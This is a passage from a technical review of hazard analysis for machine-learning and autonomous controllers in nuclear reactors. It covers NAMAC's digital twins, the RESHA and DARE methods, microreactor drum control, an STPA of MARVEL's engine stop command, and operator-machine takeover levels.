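An analysis of a plant would have to restore the control structure because, unlike the drone's network, which does everything itself, a learned controller in a plant shares the equipment with ordinary control loops, interlocks and operators. A test that omits these could miss a conflict between two controllers, or an operator taking over halfway through a disturbance. The plant controller's commands are easier to list, though, because "open the water valve" is much more definite than "avoid the obstacle".

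The analysts would also need to record every interlock action, even when the plant stays safe. If the simulated interlocks always work, even a poor controller may never cause an accident, so a success rate that counts only accidents as failures could be 100%.

Simulation makes large numbers of tests practical. HSE's limit for a control system is one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. To show with 95% confidence that a controller meets this limit, analysts would need about 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure. That is 34 years on a real plant, or 6,250 simulated runs of 48 hours, the length Alhazmi used. The result would apply only to the mix of conditions in those runs, and only as far as the simulator matches the plant.

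A controller trained on faults from a hazard analysis will probably do well when tested on those same faults, whether or not it can handle others. Analysts should therefore keep some faults out of training and use them only for the final test.

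## Machine learning in nuclear instrumentation and control

Since 2020, researchers at North Carolina State University and Idaho National Laboratory have published papers on the Nearly Autonomous Management and Control system (NAMAC), a machine-learning system that advises reactor operators. It monitors a simulated reactor, estimates conditions that the sensors cannot measure, and recommends what to do. Some of the same researchers have also developed a hazard analysis method for a nuclear plant's instrumentation and control (I&C), meaning its sensors, control systems and protection systems. They do not seem to have published a hazard analysis of NAMAC itself, but they have measured its errors in enough detail to show where one should start.

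### A failing pump

NAMAC's test case is a simulation of the Experimental Breeder Reactor II (EBR-II), which ran from 1963 to 1994. Two pumps pushed liquid sodium through its core to cool it. If one slows, less sodium flows and the fuel gets hotter. This fault is realistic. Lin (2022), in *Development of A Nearly Autonomous Management and Control System for Advanced Reactors*, lists severe damage to the shafts and seals of both pumps in 1963, and minor sticking in 1965 and 1970 after long shutdowns.

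Lin, Athe and colleagues (2020), in *Development and Assessment of a Nearly Autonomous Management and Control System*, built the first version around a single kind of failure, in which one pump lost half its speed in 50 seconds. Its advice was reasonable for that failure but became much less accurate when the pump lost more or less speed. Lin, Athe and colleagues (2021), in *Digital-Twin-Based Improvements to Diagnosis, Prognosis, Strategy Assessment, and Discrepancy Checking*, rebuilt the system for a wider range of pump failures. It works in five stages:

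1. Diagnosis: a neural network estimates the highest temperature inside the fuel, which sensors cannot easily measure, from sodium temperatures at three places.
2. Strategy inventory: written equations produce a list of ways to speed up the healthy pump, and predict the torque of both pumps for each.
3. Prognosis: another neural network forecasts the fuel temperature and the core's power for each option.
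4. Strategy assessment: a scoring rule ranks the forecasts by fuel temperature, power and strain on the pump. NAMAC recommends the option with the highest score.
5. Discrepancy checking: once the operator has accepted the recommendation, a program compares the reactor's behaviour with the forecast. If the fuel temperature or the power differs by more than 10%, it calls for a scram, a rapid shutdown of the reactor.

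The two networks are digital twins, models that follow the reactor's state through its measurements. Both learned from simulated pump failures.

In the published example, a pump starts to fail at 10 seconds and NAMAC makes its recommendation at 20 seconds. It identifies 245 of 300 options as available. The best is to raise the healthy pump's torque by about an eighth, starting at 68 seconds. The forecast peak is 609°C, below the operating limit of 685°C. Checks at 100 and 200 seconds show differences of less than 1%.

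The simulator pauses while NAMAC computes its recommendation, so the tests don't show what would happen if the advice arrived too late. Vyas and Mercangöz's tests of language models also left out the effect of delays.

The scoring rule can also favor an option that overheats the fuel. For every second of the forecast, each of the three quantities adds 5 points in its best range, adds 1 in its good range, or subtracts 10 in its bad range. A second above 685°C therefore scores 11 points lower than a second just below it, while a second with the pump in its best range scores 4 points higher than one in its good range. An option that overheats the fuel for 10 seconds can outscore one that never does if it keeps the pump in its best range for 28 seconds longer. The two-valve reactor had the same problem when its reward put a finite penalty on overheating. The researchers chose the points only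 for demonstration, and could avoid the problem by discarding any option whose forecast exceeds the limit before scoring the rest.

### How an error moves along the chain

In their 2020 paper, Lin and colleagues warned that a large error in the diagnosis twin could mislead the operator about the reactor's condition and also change the other twin's forecasts. The table shows how such an error would move through the later version.

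| Stage | What it receives | Possible effect of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy inventory | Estimated fuel temperature; expected course of the pump failure | Omits a good option, or times an option badly |
| Prognosis | Recent estimates of fuel temperature; predicted pump torques | Forecasts the wrong temperatures |
| Strategy assessment | Forecasts for every option | Ranks a poor option first |
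| Discrepancy checking | The chosen forecast; new estimates of fuel temperature; measured power | Finds agreement between two wrong temperatures |

The discrepancy checker is the main protection against bad advice, but it depends on the diagnosis twin. It has no measured fuel temperature, so it compares the forecast with the twin's latest estimate. If the twin's estimates are consistently 40°C too low, the forecast will probably be too low as well, and the forecast and estimate will agree while the fuel overheats. The checker does have measured power, but power can match its forecast even when the fuel temperature estimate is wrong.

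The 10% error limit is also generous. At the fuel's normal temperature of 606°C, it allows an error of about 61°C, while the operating limit of 685°C is only 79°C above normal. If the forecast were 630°C, the fuel could reach the operating limit without causing a scram. Lin and colleagues chose 10% for demonstration, and a real plant would need an error limit based on its safety margin.

The diagnosis twin can be sensitive to small measurement errors. The researchers compared a feedforward network, which uses only the current measurements, with a recurrent network, which also uses recent ones. When they added random noise of 0.1%, or less than half a degree, to the sodium temperature above the core, the recurrent network's typical error rose from 1.4°C to about 14°C, while the feedforward network's hardly changed. They still chose the recurrent network because it performed better with unfamiliar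 pump failures and with noise in the other two temperatures. When the pump lost 75% of its capacity, rather than the 50% used in training, the recurrent network's typical error was 1.2°C, compared with 4.8°C for the feedforward network. They also cite separate tests in which a recurrent network with four inputs tolerated noise and sensor drift.

The prognosis twin's typical error in fuel temperature was about 3°C when it had at least 5 seconds of recent history, but 47°C when it had none. A CHAZOP team would therefore ask what NAMAC does just after a restart or a lost data link, when it may have no history.

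The tests did not cover one important way errors could enter the forecasts. The strategy inventory's torque predictions depend on how far the failing pump will slow down and when it will stop slowing. The diagnosis twin should eventually supply these values, but the tests used assumed ones. An operator facing a real pump failure would not know them, and a wrong guess could make every option's forecast wrong in the same direction.

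Lin and colleagues also simulated 46 pump failures of different sizes and speeds. Forecast errors grew sharply when a pump lost all its torque, and when it lost torque faster than 5% per second. In three cases with a total loss at 10% per second, the difference exceeded the checker's limit, which would cause a scram. It is encouraging that the checker reacted where the forecasts were worst. However, the same simulation program produced the training data and stood in for the reactor, so the tests could not reveal a mistake in the simulator. The researchers chose this setup to separate the networks' errors from the simulator's.

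An STPA of NAMAC would begin with the commands. Two unsafe control actions are "NAMAC recommends speeding up the healthy pump too late" and "checker does not call for a scram when the fuel is too hot", and the measured errors suggest causes for each. The analysis would also have to establish who or what acts on a call for a scram. The 2021 paper describes the call in one place as a signal to the operator and in another as a command that shuts down the simulated reactor. These are different control structures, because an operator may hesitate or refuse. The difference also matters for microreactors, some of which might run with no operator on site.

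### Putting a number on trust

In *Uncertainty quantification and software risk analysis for digital twins*, Lin, Bao and Dinh (2021) review methods for assessing NAMAC more fully. They recommend assessing its digital twins from the bottom up, by measuring the uncertainty in each, and from the top down, by analysing the risks of the software as a whole. They survey hazard analysis methods that might suit the twins, among other techniques, as a starting point for later work, but do not carry out a hazard analysis of NAMAC.

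*Trustworthiness Modeling and Evaluation for a Nearly Autonomous Management and Control System* (Wang, Lin and Dinh, 2024) estimates how far people should believe the recommendations of that system, known as NAMAC. It uses a Bayesian network, a diagram that combines the probabilities of related statements, to derive a 70% belief that NAMAC can give correct recommendations, based on evidence gathered during development.

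To get this figure, they rated each piece of evidence high, medium or low and converted the ratings to 100%, 70% and 20%. They gave a high rating to the tuning of the networks and low ratings to the validation of the simulator, the studies of uncertainty in the simulator and in the twins, and the risk testing of the whole system. By their weights, the twins score only about 58%. The total reaches 70% because they assume that NAMAC's overall structure is adequate.

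NAMAC received low ratings for several reasons. Nobody had compared the simulated peak fuel temperature with an experiment, although NAMAC bases its advice on that temperature. The experiments on EBR-II also did not cover all the conditions that NAMAC is meant to handle. No one had done a comprehensive risk assessment of the system, and it could not detect failed sensors.

Wang and colleagues also calculated a belief of 79% for NAMAC in operation, assuming that all its run-time checks give good results. This is roughly 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.99, where the two values of 0.9 are their own confidence that the discrepancy limits for power and temperature are right. Choosing 0.8 for each would have given 63%. They acknowledge that these values are subjective, and their calculation correctly shows that the limits are the first thing to improve. The 79% should not be used as a success rate in a safety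 case, because it is a belief.

The values of 0.99 come from tests of an added check on whether current conditions fall within the range the diagnosis twin was trained on. When the check classifies conditions as within that range, it is correct about 99% of the time. As at Kawasaki, this figure does not measure the share of out-of-range states that the check misses.

The added check has a clear response, which the published summary for Kawasaki lacks. If the reactor's state is outside the trained range when the discrepancy checker runs, the checker calls for a scram. This is simple and cautious, though every false warning would shut down the reactor. Wang and colleagues also changed the checker to compare values at single moments instead of time averages. Averaging can hide a short temperature peak, but single-moment comparisons made every 100 seconds can also miss one completely.

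### RESHA and common cause failures

Idaho National Laboratory developed its hazard analysis method for conventional digital instrumentation and control. Nuclear plants use several copies of the same equipment to protect against single failures. A digital reactor trip system may have four divisions, each of which reads the sensors and can vote to shut the reactor down. If all four run the same program, a mistake in it could disable them together. When one cause defeats several supposedly independent components like this, it is called a common cause failure.

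The laboratory's method is called redundancy-guided systems-theoretic hazard analysis, or RESHA. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2021), in *An Integrated Risk Assessment Process of Safety-Related Digital I&C Systems*, describe seven steps:

1. Collect the design information.
2. Draw a fault tree of the hardware with an unwanted event at the top, such as "the trip system fails to shut down the reactor".
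3. Draw an STPA control structure that shows every redundant part, and list the unsafe control actions.
4. Add the relevant unsafe control actions to the fault tree as software failures.
5. Identify groups of identical components, and add the failures that could affect a whole group together.
6. Find the smallest combinations of failures that produce the event at the top. A combination with only one member is a single point of failure.
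7. Look for the causes of the critical failures and ways to remove them.

Ordinary STPA leaves redundancy until its last step, when analysts look for causes. Zhang and colleagues include redundancy in the control structure because analysts might otherwise overlook common cause failures. The fault tree adds a way to combine failures and calculate their probability, which STPA also lacks.

The demonstration used a four-division trip system similar to those in modern plants. Software failure probabilities came from a companion method, BAHAMAS, which starts from the chance that people make mistakes while developing the software and fail to catch them. The estimated failure probability was 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ for one of the processors that compare measurements with trip limits, and 8.5 × 10⁻⁶ for all such processors in the four divisions failing together. If four of these processors failed independently,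 the chance of losing all of them would be about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶, so the common cause makes the loss roughly ten billion times as likely.

The whole trip system had an estimated failure probability of 1.3 × 10⁻⁶, compared with 4.3 × 10⁻⁶ for an older analogue system with two divisions. The 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ figure is lower than the probability of losing all the processors, so the fault tree must include some other way to trip the reactor. The largest contributor was a common-cause mechanical failure that stops the control rods from dropping into the core. In a model of a typical pressurized-water plant, the new system reduced the estimated frequency of core damage due to one group of accidents from 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ to 6.4 × 10⁻⁷ per reactor per year.

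RESHA identifies specific hazards, and a separate reliability analysis estimates how likely they are. But this trip system contains no machine learning. Zhang and colleagues mention only that their wider risk assessment process had been suggested for NAMAC's digital twins.

The method would suit NAMAC in one respect, because it could expose a shared dependency. In a fault tree whose top event is "no call for a scram when the fuel is too hot", the forecast and the discrepancy check both depend on the diagnosis twin, although they look like separate branches. A low reading from that twin could be enough to cause the event if the power happens to match its forecast. A real reactor would also have its own trip system, and the analysts would have to find out whether it shares any sensors with NAMAC.

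BAHAMAS would be harder to apply because it traces software failures to human mistakes, and a network can give a wrong answer even if nobody made a mistake in its code. The cause may be a gap in the training data that nobody could have been expected to notice. Redundancy would not help much, because identical networks that receive the same measurements make the same errors. Networks trained separately on the same simulator could still all learn the simulator's errors.

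### Filtering out unreliable predictions

Three years later, the laboratory extended its work to machine learning in a project report, *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment of Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control*. In it, Shorthill, Chen and colleagues (2024) present a filter called Data Auditing for Reliability Evaluation (DARE) and test it on a NAMAC diagnosis twin. A journal paper, *Evaluating the reliability of machine-learning-based predictions used in nuclear power plant instrumentation* (2024), appears to cover the same work. In the project report, they also test language models as assistants for STPA, which is a separate subject from the hazards of a learned controller.

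DARE accepts a prediction only if the training data contain similar cases. It compares the twin's inputs and its prediction with nearby training examples, and gives each example a closeness K between 0 and 1. An identical case scores 1. The score for the prediction is

r = Q × (K₁ + K₂ + K₃) / 3

where Q measures how well the twin performed in training. With the settings used in the main tests, a training example that differs by 10°C in one temperature and matches in everything else has a closeness of 0.2. The filter rejects any prediction with r below 0.5. If the three examples differ from the new case in one temperature only, and by the same amount, they must therefore be within about 4.3°C of it.

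The digital twin in these tests was a feedforward network that estimated peak fuel temperature from the sodium flow and the temperature above the core. It was trained on 125 simulated pump failures and tested on three sets of 255 failures, with 510,000 predictions per set. A prediction counted as correct if it was within 10°C of the simulated value.

| Test set | Wrong predictions without DARE | Predictions accepted by DARE | Wrong predictions accepted |
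|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training data | 16% | 75% | 0 |
| Hotter fuel | 21% | 32% | 0 |
| Cooler fuel | 24% | 41% | 0 |

DARE removed every wrong prediction but also rejected many correct ones. When the fuel was hotter than in training, nearly four-fifths of the twin's predictions were correct, but DARE accepted only about a third of all predictions. An operator would therefore lose most of the twin's estimates in those conditions. The report's design switches to another method when this happens, but that method would need its own hazard analysis.

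The zeros are also weaker evidence than they look, because the 510,000 predictions in each set come from only 255 pump failures. If each failure counts as one trial, the true share of failures with at least one accepted error could be as high as 1.2% (at 95% confidence). Tuning the filter's distances to the training data, so that it would reject fewer correct predictions, let some wrong ones through in the test.

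Another test simulated a faulty thermometer whose reading drifted by 0.1°C per second. DARE rejected every prediction that was wrong by more than 10°C, because the false temperature no longer matched the flow in any training case. A false reading that resembled another familiar state would pass, because the filter checks only whether a combination of readings is familiar. The tests let only one input drift at a time.

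Shorthill and colleagues call r an "instantaneous success rate", but it does not behave like a probability. They set Q to 1 for the tests, so r measured only similarity. In the test set most like the training data, every prediction with r above 0.5 was correct, but so were about 37% of those with r below 0.5. The filter may still be useful, but r needs further work before it can be used as a failure probability in a fault tree.

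The report has a similar difficulty with reliability over time. Its first formula treats each prediction as a new chance to fail, so with an average r of 0.95, reliability falls below 1% after 100 predictions. The report objects to this on the grounds that software does not wear out, and prefers a constant value of 0.95. If r were a true probability and errors were independent, 0.95 would be the chance that the next prediction is right, and the figure below 1% would be the chance that the next 100 are all right. A twin that makes ten predictions per second makes 100 in ten seconds. A hazard analyst needs to know how many wrong predictions in a row it would take to produce a dangerous recommendation, and the tests do not cover this.

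DARE estimates whether a temperature prediction is reliable. It does not identify hazards, nor does it examine what NAMAC would recommend or what the operator would do next. Analysts have used RESHA to find hazards in a digital system without machine learning, and DARE to measure errors in a machine-learning system. An analysis that combined the two could add "the diagnosis twin underestimates the temperature and the filter accepts the estimate" to a fault tree and trace it to a missed scram.

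### The US regulator

Zhang and colleagues report that software common cause failure remains an obstacle to approving digital safety systems in the United States, and that systems with several layers of redundancy are a particular concern in licensing by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC has supported the use of risk estimates in regulation since 1995, as far as methods and data allow, but analysts have mostly assessed diversity (different kinds of equipment) and defence in depth (successive layers of protection) without probabilities. The laboratory designed its process to find the failures with RESHA and estimate their likelihood and consequences in later steps.

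Wang and colleagues report that the NRC has identified the trustworthiness of AI as a possible technical consideration in its decisions and a key area for research. The NRC also helped fund their study through a grant for work on automation based on digital twins.

Lin notes that NAMAC's development process is adapted from an NRC guide to methods for analysing transients and accidents. Using a familiar procedure should make the work easier for a regulator to follow. But it does not fill the gaps that Wang and colleagues found, and an applicant would still need experimental evidence for the simulated fuel temperatures and a risk assessment of the whole system.

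## Autonomous control concepts for microreactors

A microreactor would produce roughly 1 to 20 megawatts of electricity, compared with about a thousand from a large nuclear unit. It would earn much less, so each operator's wages would take a larger share of its income. Ramuhalli and Cetiner (2019), in *Concepts for Autonomous Operation of Microreactors*, give this as a main reason why designers want few or no staff on site. Many proposed sites are also remote, which makes operation and maintenance harder.

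US rules require a licensed operator at the controls from a reactor's first operation until its decommissioning, with a formal handover of responsibility even for a toilet break, according to Cetiner and Ramuhalli (2019) in *Transformational Challenge Reactor Autonomous Control System Framework and Key Enabling Technologies*. They expect a highly autonomous reactor will need strong passive safety and little radioactive material before the regulator accepts a smaller crew or a remote control room.

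### What the controller would have to do

At constant power, each fission causes, on average, exactly one more. The controller maintains this balance by moving neutron absorbers, either rods that slide into the core or drums that turn an absorbing side towards it. It must also keep heat leaving the core as fast as the core produces it. Ordinary feedback loops control both well in existing plants.

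Load changes are harder. Almost all US nuclear plants run at constant power, but a microreactor on a small grid would have to follow demand, and some would switch between generating electricity and supplying industrial heat. The core contains xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons. After a change in power, the amount of xenon drifts for hours, so the controller has to keep correcting for it.

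Autonomous control would differ most from current practice when something fails. In existing plants, a protection system shuts the reactor down automatically, but people diagnose the problem and decide what to do next. An autonomous controller would have to detect a failing pump or a drifting sensor, then choose whether to continue, reduce power or shut down. It would often lack information, because small, hot cores have little room for instruments. Ramuhalli and Cetiner also expect frequent load changes to cause more upsets than steady operation.

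### Finite state machines at Oak Ridge

Cetiner and Ramuhalli of Oak Ridge National Laboratory planned the control system for the Transformational Challenge Reactor, a small helium-cooled design with a 3D-printed core. They reviewed several ways for a computer to choose actions, including the Markov decision processes that underlie reinforcement learning, and settled on finite state machines.

A finite state machine is always in one state from a fixed list, such as "hot standby" or "full power", and written rules determine which state comes next. Mathematically, it has a set of states X, a set of events E, a starting state, a set of end states and a function

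f : X × E → X

that gives the next state for each combination of state and event.

One reason for choosing state machines was that engineers had already used them in robots and self-driving cars. Methods that search for the best action had few industrial uses and could have delayed a tight schedule. State machines also suit start-up and shutdown, which operators already carry out step by step from written procedures. Engineers can also prove properties of state machines, which should make testing and approval easier.

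Ramuhalli and Cetiner model three groups of control rods with the commands stop, insert and withdraw, and describe two properties to prove about the model. The model is "non-blocking" if it can reach an end state from every state it can enter, so a start-up never gets stuck. It is "controllable" if the plant cannot move by itself into a state for which the supervising program has no rule.

Neither property makes the program safe, because a program that withdraws the rods too fast during start-up can still reach full power without getting stuck. Like the search in STPA-RL, the proofs cover only the events in the model. A hazard analysis could supply missing events and a list of states to forbid.

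Under the general requirements in the same report, an autonomous controller must always give the same output for the same input, allow tests that cover most of its behaviour, and provide a reason for each decision. A trained neural network with fixed parameters can easily meet the first requirement but would struggle with the other two.

Cetiner and Ramuhalli also limited the possible harm by giving the autonomous system no safety function. The reactor could run without it, it could not override the operators, and a separate protection system would shut the reactor down if the autonomous system failed to act. The protection system also guards against many wrong commands, because it acts on measurements such as core temperature and helium flow. It would not respond to damage that those measurements do not detect, such as metal fatigue from repeated temperature swings within the limits. The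 Oak Ridge work sets requirements for the controller but does not analyze each unsafe command the controller could issue.

### An STPA of the MARVEL microreactor

*FY25 Security Inclusive Model-Based Systems Engineering Project* (Eggers, Sinha Roy and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the hazards of a single command in MARVEL, a small test reactor designed by Idaho National Laboratory. A liquid alloy of sodium and potassium carries heat away from MARVEL's core by natural convection. Four Stirling engines, which run on the expansion and contraction of a sealed gas, turn the heat into electricity. Because the engines also draw heat out of the reactor, stopping one at the wrong time can affect the core.

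The researchers combined STPA with cyber-informed engineering, in which engineers limit the damage from a digital fault or attack by changing the physical design as well as protecting the computers.

In the control structure, the operator works at a screen in a separate building. The command "Engine STOP" travels through the plant's control system to a control unit, which stops the engine. Information about the engine's status and its cooling water returns along the same path. The control unit also stops the engine automatically if the water flow falls below 20 litres per minute, and the plant's control system sends a stop signal after a reactor trip. Someone standing next to the engine can use a local panel instead of the screen.

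The analysis identified six unsafe control actions:

| Kind | Unsafe control action | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | No stop command when cooling water falls below 20 litres per minute | Engine damage |
| Not given | No stop command after the reactor has shut down | Overcooling, cracked metal, possible radioactive release |
| Given | Stop command while the reactor is at power | Reactor heats up and trips |
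| Too early | Stop command before reactor power has fallen far enough | Reactor heats up and trips |
| Too late | Stop command some time after the water flow has fallen too low | Engine damage |
| Too late | Stop command some time after the reactor has shut down | Overcooling, cracked metal, possible radioactive release |

Overcooling has the worst consequences. After a shutdown the core produces much less heat, but a running engine keeps removing heat. The metal around the coolant can then cool so quickly that it cracks.

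Eggers and colleagues worked out 45 loss scenarios for three of the six actions, with accidental causes and, where relevant, deliberate ones. For example, someone might leave the local panel on the wrong setting, so that the engine receives no command or two conflicting ones. The researchers then proposed changes to the design and to security:

- Add a second flow switch, wired directly to the engine, that works even if the control unit fails.
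- Give operators a separate stop circuit.
- Install an intermediate cooling system that can isolate the reactor's coolant from the engines.
- Test throughout development that a reactor trip really does stop the engines.
- Lock the local panel, control access to the maintenance laptop and divide the network into protected zones.

The researchers have yet to evaluate these proposals, some of which conflict with each other. The second flow switch makes it less likely that an engine will run without cooling water, but a false reading from it could stop the engine while the reactor is at power. The researchers acknowledge that the switch adds a new way to fail.

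One proposal resembles a change that MARVEL's designers made in 2025, when they added an intermediate cooling loop and moved the engines out of the reactor pit. They did this partly because of the overcooling hazard and partly because the engines were less reliable on top of the reactor. This is unusually clear evidence of a hazard leading to a redesign, although Eggers and colleagues do not credit the STPA with discovering the hazard.

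The analysed system contains no machine learning. The control unit follows programmed logic, and the researchers' simulation uses ordinary PID control for the pumps. If a neural network replaced the programmed logic, most of the new causes would fall under one existing entry, "design flaw" in the control unit. Analysts would have to expand that entry to cover the network's training, for example with DeepSTPA's extra control loops.

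The study also leaves out the drums that control the nuclear reaction, though the researchers plan to add them later. The learned controllers from the University of Michigan operate those drums.

### Learned control of the drums

Tunkle, Abdulraheem and colleagues (2025), in *Nuclear Microreactor Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained controllers for a simulation of Holos-Quad, a gas-cooled reactor that would fit in a shipping container. It has eight drums around its core. Turning a drum outward adds reactivity, which measures how far the reactor is from a steady chain reaction. Positive reactivity makes the power rise. For a drum at angle θ from its fully inward position, the simulation uses

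ρ(θ) = (ρ_max / 2) × (1 − cos θ)

where ρ_max is the most reactivity the drum can add. A 10° turn from the fully inward position adds 0.8% of that maximum, but a 10° turn around the midpoint adds 8.7%, or about eleven times as much. An STPA of the drums would therefore have to include the starting angle in the context of each unsafe command.

The researchers compared PID control with a single learned controller and with a group of eight, one for each drum, that shared information about the core. In short power changes, reinforcement learning followed the target more closely than PID, and *Machine Learning Could Enable Automated Microreactor Control* (James, 2025) reports a reduction in error of more than 50%. Over 300 minutes, when xenon had the most effect, PID was more accurate. The learned controller still stayed within 1% of the target, although it had trained only on short changes.

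With random noise in the power measurement, the learned controllers made smaller errors than PID and used less control effort. The University of Michigan's *Reinforcement learning for nuclear microreactor control* (2025) describes the effort as up to 150% lower. Effort cannot fall by more than 100%, so the figure may mean that PID used up to two and a half times as much.

A sensor that consistently reads low, like the pressure sensor in Vyas and Mercangöz's tests, is more dangerous than one with random noise, because random noise tends to average out.

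The simulator's more basic limitation is that it treats the whole core as a single point. If one drum turned too far outward, that side of a real core would get hotter, but the simulator would show only the change in total power. The eight controllers learned to keep the drums symmetrical, which a standard single controller could not, but the simulator cannot show how much local overheating would follow if they failed. *Multistep Criticality Search and Power Shaping in Microreactors with Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an earlier paper from the same group, used a more detailed simulation of a different design and included the distribution of power across the core.

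Neither the abstract of the Holos-Quad paper nor the University of Michigan's summary mentions a hazard analysis. The university does say that the method needs extensive validation under more realistic conditions, and that load changes are easier to model than a start-up.

### Learned control on a real reactor

So far, the hazard analysis covers a conventional controller, and the learned controllers have only performance results. The same is true of NAMAC and RESHA. *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (2025) surveys earlier learned reactor controllers and also describes their results mainly as better tracking than PID.

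Some projects build in safety limits. *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024) describes a controller, trained under constraints, for a simulated high-temperature reactor. A further limit applied to its actions when it ran on a more detailed model. These limits, like those set for learned controllers of chemical reactors, are not a hazard analysis.

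Learned control has moved beyond simulation. In July 2026, researchers announced that a reinforcement-learning model had adjusted the power of PUR-1, a low-power research reactor at Purdue University in Indiana. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026), the system linked computers in Idaho, a cloud service in Virginia and the reactor itself. It moved an auxiliary control rod to smooth out small changes in power, without anyone at the reactor having to move a rod by hand.

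One of the laboratory's directors said that "the safety case is what makes this real" and that the reactor's own safety controls always took precedence. That is a strong safeguard, but neither the laboratory's announcement nor Nuclear News' *Researchers demonstrate remote real-time adjustment of PUR-1 reactor* (2026) describes individual hazards. Purdue may have analysed them in documents that neither account mentions. Such an analysis would need to cover what the rod does if the connection fails while it is moving, and whether a delayed command could still take effect.

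Slides from March on a second project at PUR-1 describe its safeguards in more detail (Chatzidakis, 2026). Learned models diagnose the reactor's condition and forecast the effect of each possible action. Written rules restrict the available actions, and the system discards any action forecast to break a safety limit before it chooses the one with the highest score. NAMAC's scoring rule did not discard such actions. Tests of the PUR-1 system included load changes and false sensor data from a simulated attacker. The attack tests come closer to a hazard analysis because they start from a specific cause, but the slides do not trace the full range of causes and consequences.

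The project's partners at the University of New Mexico have connected a simulated microreactor to a controller that uses a trained neural network, according to UNM-ISNPS (2024). UNM-ISNPS's *Testing and Demonstration of Remote and Autonomous Control Architecture* (2026) reports that, in a later test of remote control, students at Purdue started up the simulated reactor from Indiana.

A learned controller has now run on a real reactor, but the public accounts describe its safeguards without a hazard analysis. The type of controller may not be the main reason the analysis is missing. MARVEL's engineers had panels, cables and cooling loops to examine, and could still change the design. The Michigan researchers wanted to know whether their method could control a reactor at all. Oak Ridge's conventional controller has no published list of unsafe commands either, while the learned controllers at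 Yokkaichi and Kawasaki have published assessments, though thin ones.

### How much passive safety covers

Designers argue that physics limits the harm a bad controller can do. *Human Factors Considerations for Automating Microreactors* (Fleming, Nyre-Yu and Luxat, 2020), a report for the US nuclear regulator, defines a passive safety system as one that relies on natural laws, material properties and stored energy, and needs no outside power or signals. With such a system, neither a person nor a computer should have to do much to keep the reactor safe.

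Many microreactor designs also regulate themselves. As the core gets hotter, its reactivity falls, which reduces the power. If other effects stay constant, the temperature settles at a new level where

temperature rise = added reactivity / reactivity lost per degree

Suppose a core loses 5 units of reactivity for each degree Celsius it heats up. If the controller mistakenly adds 100 units, the temperature eventually settles 20°C higher. If it adds 2,000 units, the temperature would have to rise by 400°C to offset them, and a sudden addition could cause a dangerous power surge before the reactor settled. How well this feedback protects the reactor therefore depends on how far and how fast the controller can move the control drums.

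Passive safety also covers some hazards much better than others:

| What a bad controller might do | How far passive safety helps |
|---|---|
| Turn the drums too far outward | Limits the power rise if the drums add little reactivity and move slowly |
| Stop removing heat while the reactor is at power | Reduces power as the core heats up, but the remaining heat still needs a way out |
| Keep removing heat after a shutdown | Does not prevent overcooling |
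| Make one side of the core hotter than the other | Reduces power, but may not prevent local damage |
| Change the temperature repeatedly | Does not prevent metal fatigue |
| Shut down the reactor unnecessarily | Keeps the reactor safe but does not restore the electricity supply |

MARVEL shows why overcooling needs separate attention. Natural convection protects well against overheating, but if an engine fails to stop when it should, convection also keeps carrying heat to it from the core. The resulting overcooling could crack the coolant boundary, which is one of the barriers against a radioactive release.

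Passive cooling can also fail. Small differences in pressure drive natural circulation, so even a modest loss of heat transfer may stop it. An earthquake could cause such a loss by knocking cooling fins off a heat exchanger. Fleming and colleagues therefore divide designs by how soon people would have to act. If the surrounding air can absorb the remaining heat indefinitely, nobody may need to go to the site. If cooling deteriorates over a day or more, there may be time to send people and equipment, though a remote site could need longer. If it deteriorates within a few hours, they must already be there, and a remote operator who can only send commands may be unable to help.

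The case for passive safety is strongest when engineers also limit the control drums' range and speed with hardware that the learned controller cannot change. They can then calculate the worst temperature rise from those limits without understanding the controller. They would still need to analyze overcooling, fatigue and uneven heating separately.

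## Control shared between operators and AI in reactors

When an automatic controller fails, an operator usually has to take over, and the takeover can also go wrong. Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues at the engineering firm Mott MacDonald apply STPA to this takeover in *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors* (2025). Small modular reactors, which factories would build in sections, rely heavily on passive safety, but some of their protection will still depend on electrical power or on people.

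Mascherona and colleagues define the "automation hazard" as an inadequate transfer of responsibility between person and machine, in either direction, that leads to a loss of control over radiation exposure, radioactive material or radioactive waste. They argue that a plant can become highly automated only if the risk of these transfers is acceptable. They cite a 2024 paper by Seth Baum for the claim that the transfer is highly risky. That paper is about large language models seizing power over humanity, which has little to do with an operator taking the controls, so evidence for the hazard has to come from plants.

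### Five levels of automation

| Level | Who controls the process |
|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | The person monitors, decides and acts |
| 2. Basic automation | The person decides, helped by alarms, displays and trend analysis |
| 3. Intermediate automation | Person and machine share control; the person can override the machine and steps in when a fallback trigger appears |
| 4. High automation | The machine controls under constant supervision; the person intervenes in an emergency or at the machine's request |
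| 5. Full automation | The machine decides alone; the person makes only high-level decisions, such as when to do maintenance |

A fallback trigger is a sign that the machine should no longer be in control. It might be a breached safety margin, a fault in the automation or conditions the designers did not plan for.

The analysis covers only Levels 3 and 4 because those are the only levels at which a person and a machine both control the process. Mascherona and colleagues rule out Level 5 for nuclear plants. Advisory mode corresponds to Level 2, and the closed-loop controllers at Yokkaichi and Kawasaki would probably count as Level 3 or 4.

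### Seven actions and how they become unsafe

The researchers identify seven generic control actions. The table pairs each with unsafe versions from their results.

| Control action | Unsafe if missing, late or incomplete | Unsafe if done wrongly or at the wrong moment |
|---|---|---|
| Person watches for fallback triggers | Does not watch while the machine is in control | Keeps watching after a trigger has appeared, instead of taking over |
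| Machine checks for fallback triggers, including its own faults | Misses a trigger, or stops checking before the takeover is complete | Checks for the wrong triggers |
| Machine requests a takeover | Makes no request, or makes it when the critical phase has already begun | None published |
| Person asks the machine to give back control | Does not ask, asks late, or does not complete the takeover | Asks without a trigger, in a phase that the machine should control |
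| Person takes over from the machine | Does not respond to the machine's request | Takes over before understanding the state of the plant |
| Person passes control to the machine | Keeps control in a phase that only the machine can handle safely | Passes control despite a fallback trigger |
| Machine takes over from the person | Does not act, or acts late, when the person is inactive or incapacitated | None published |

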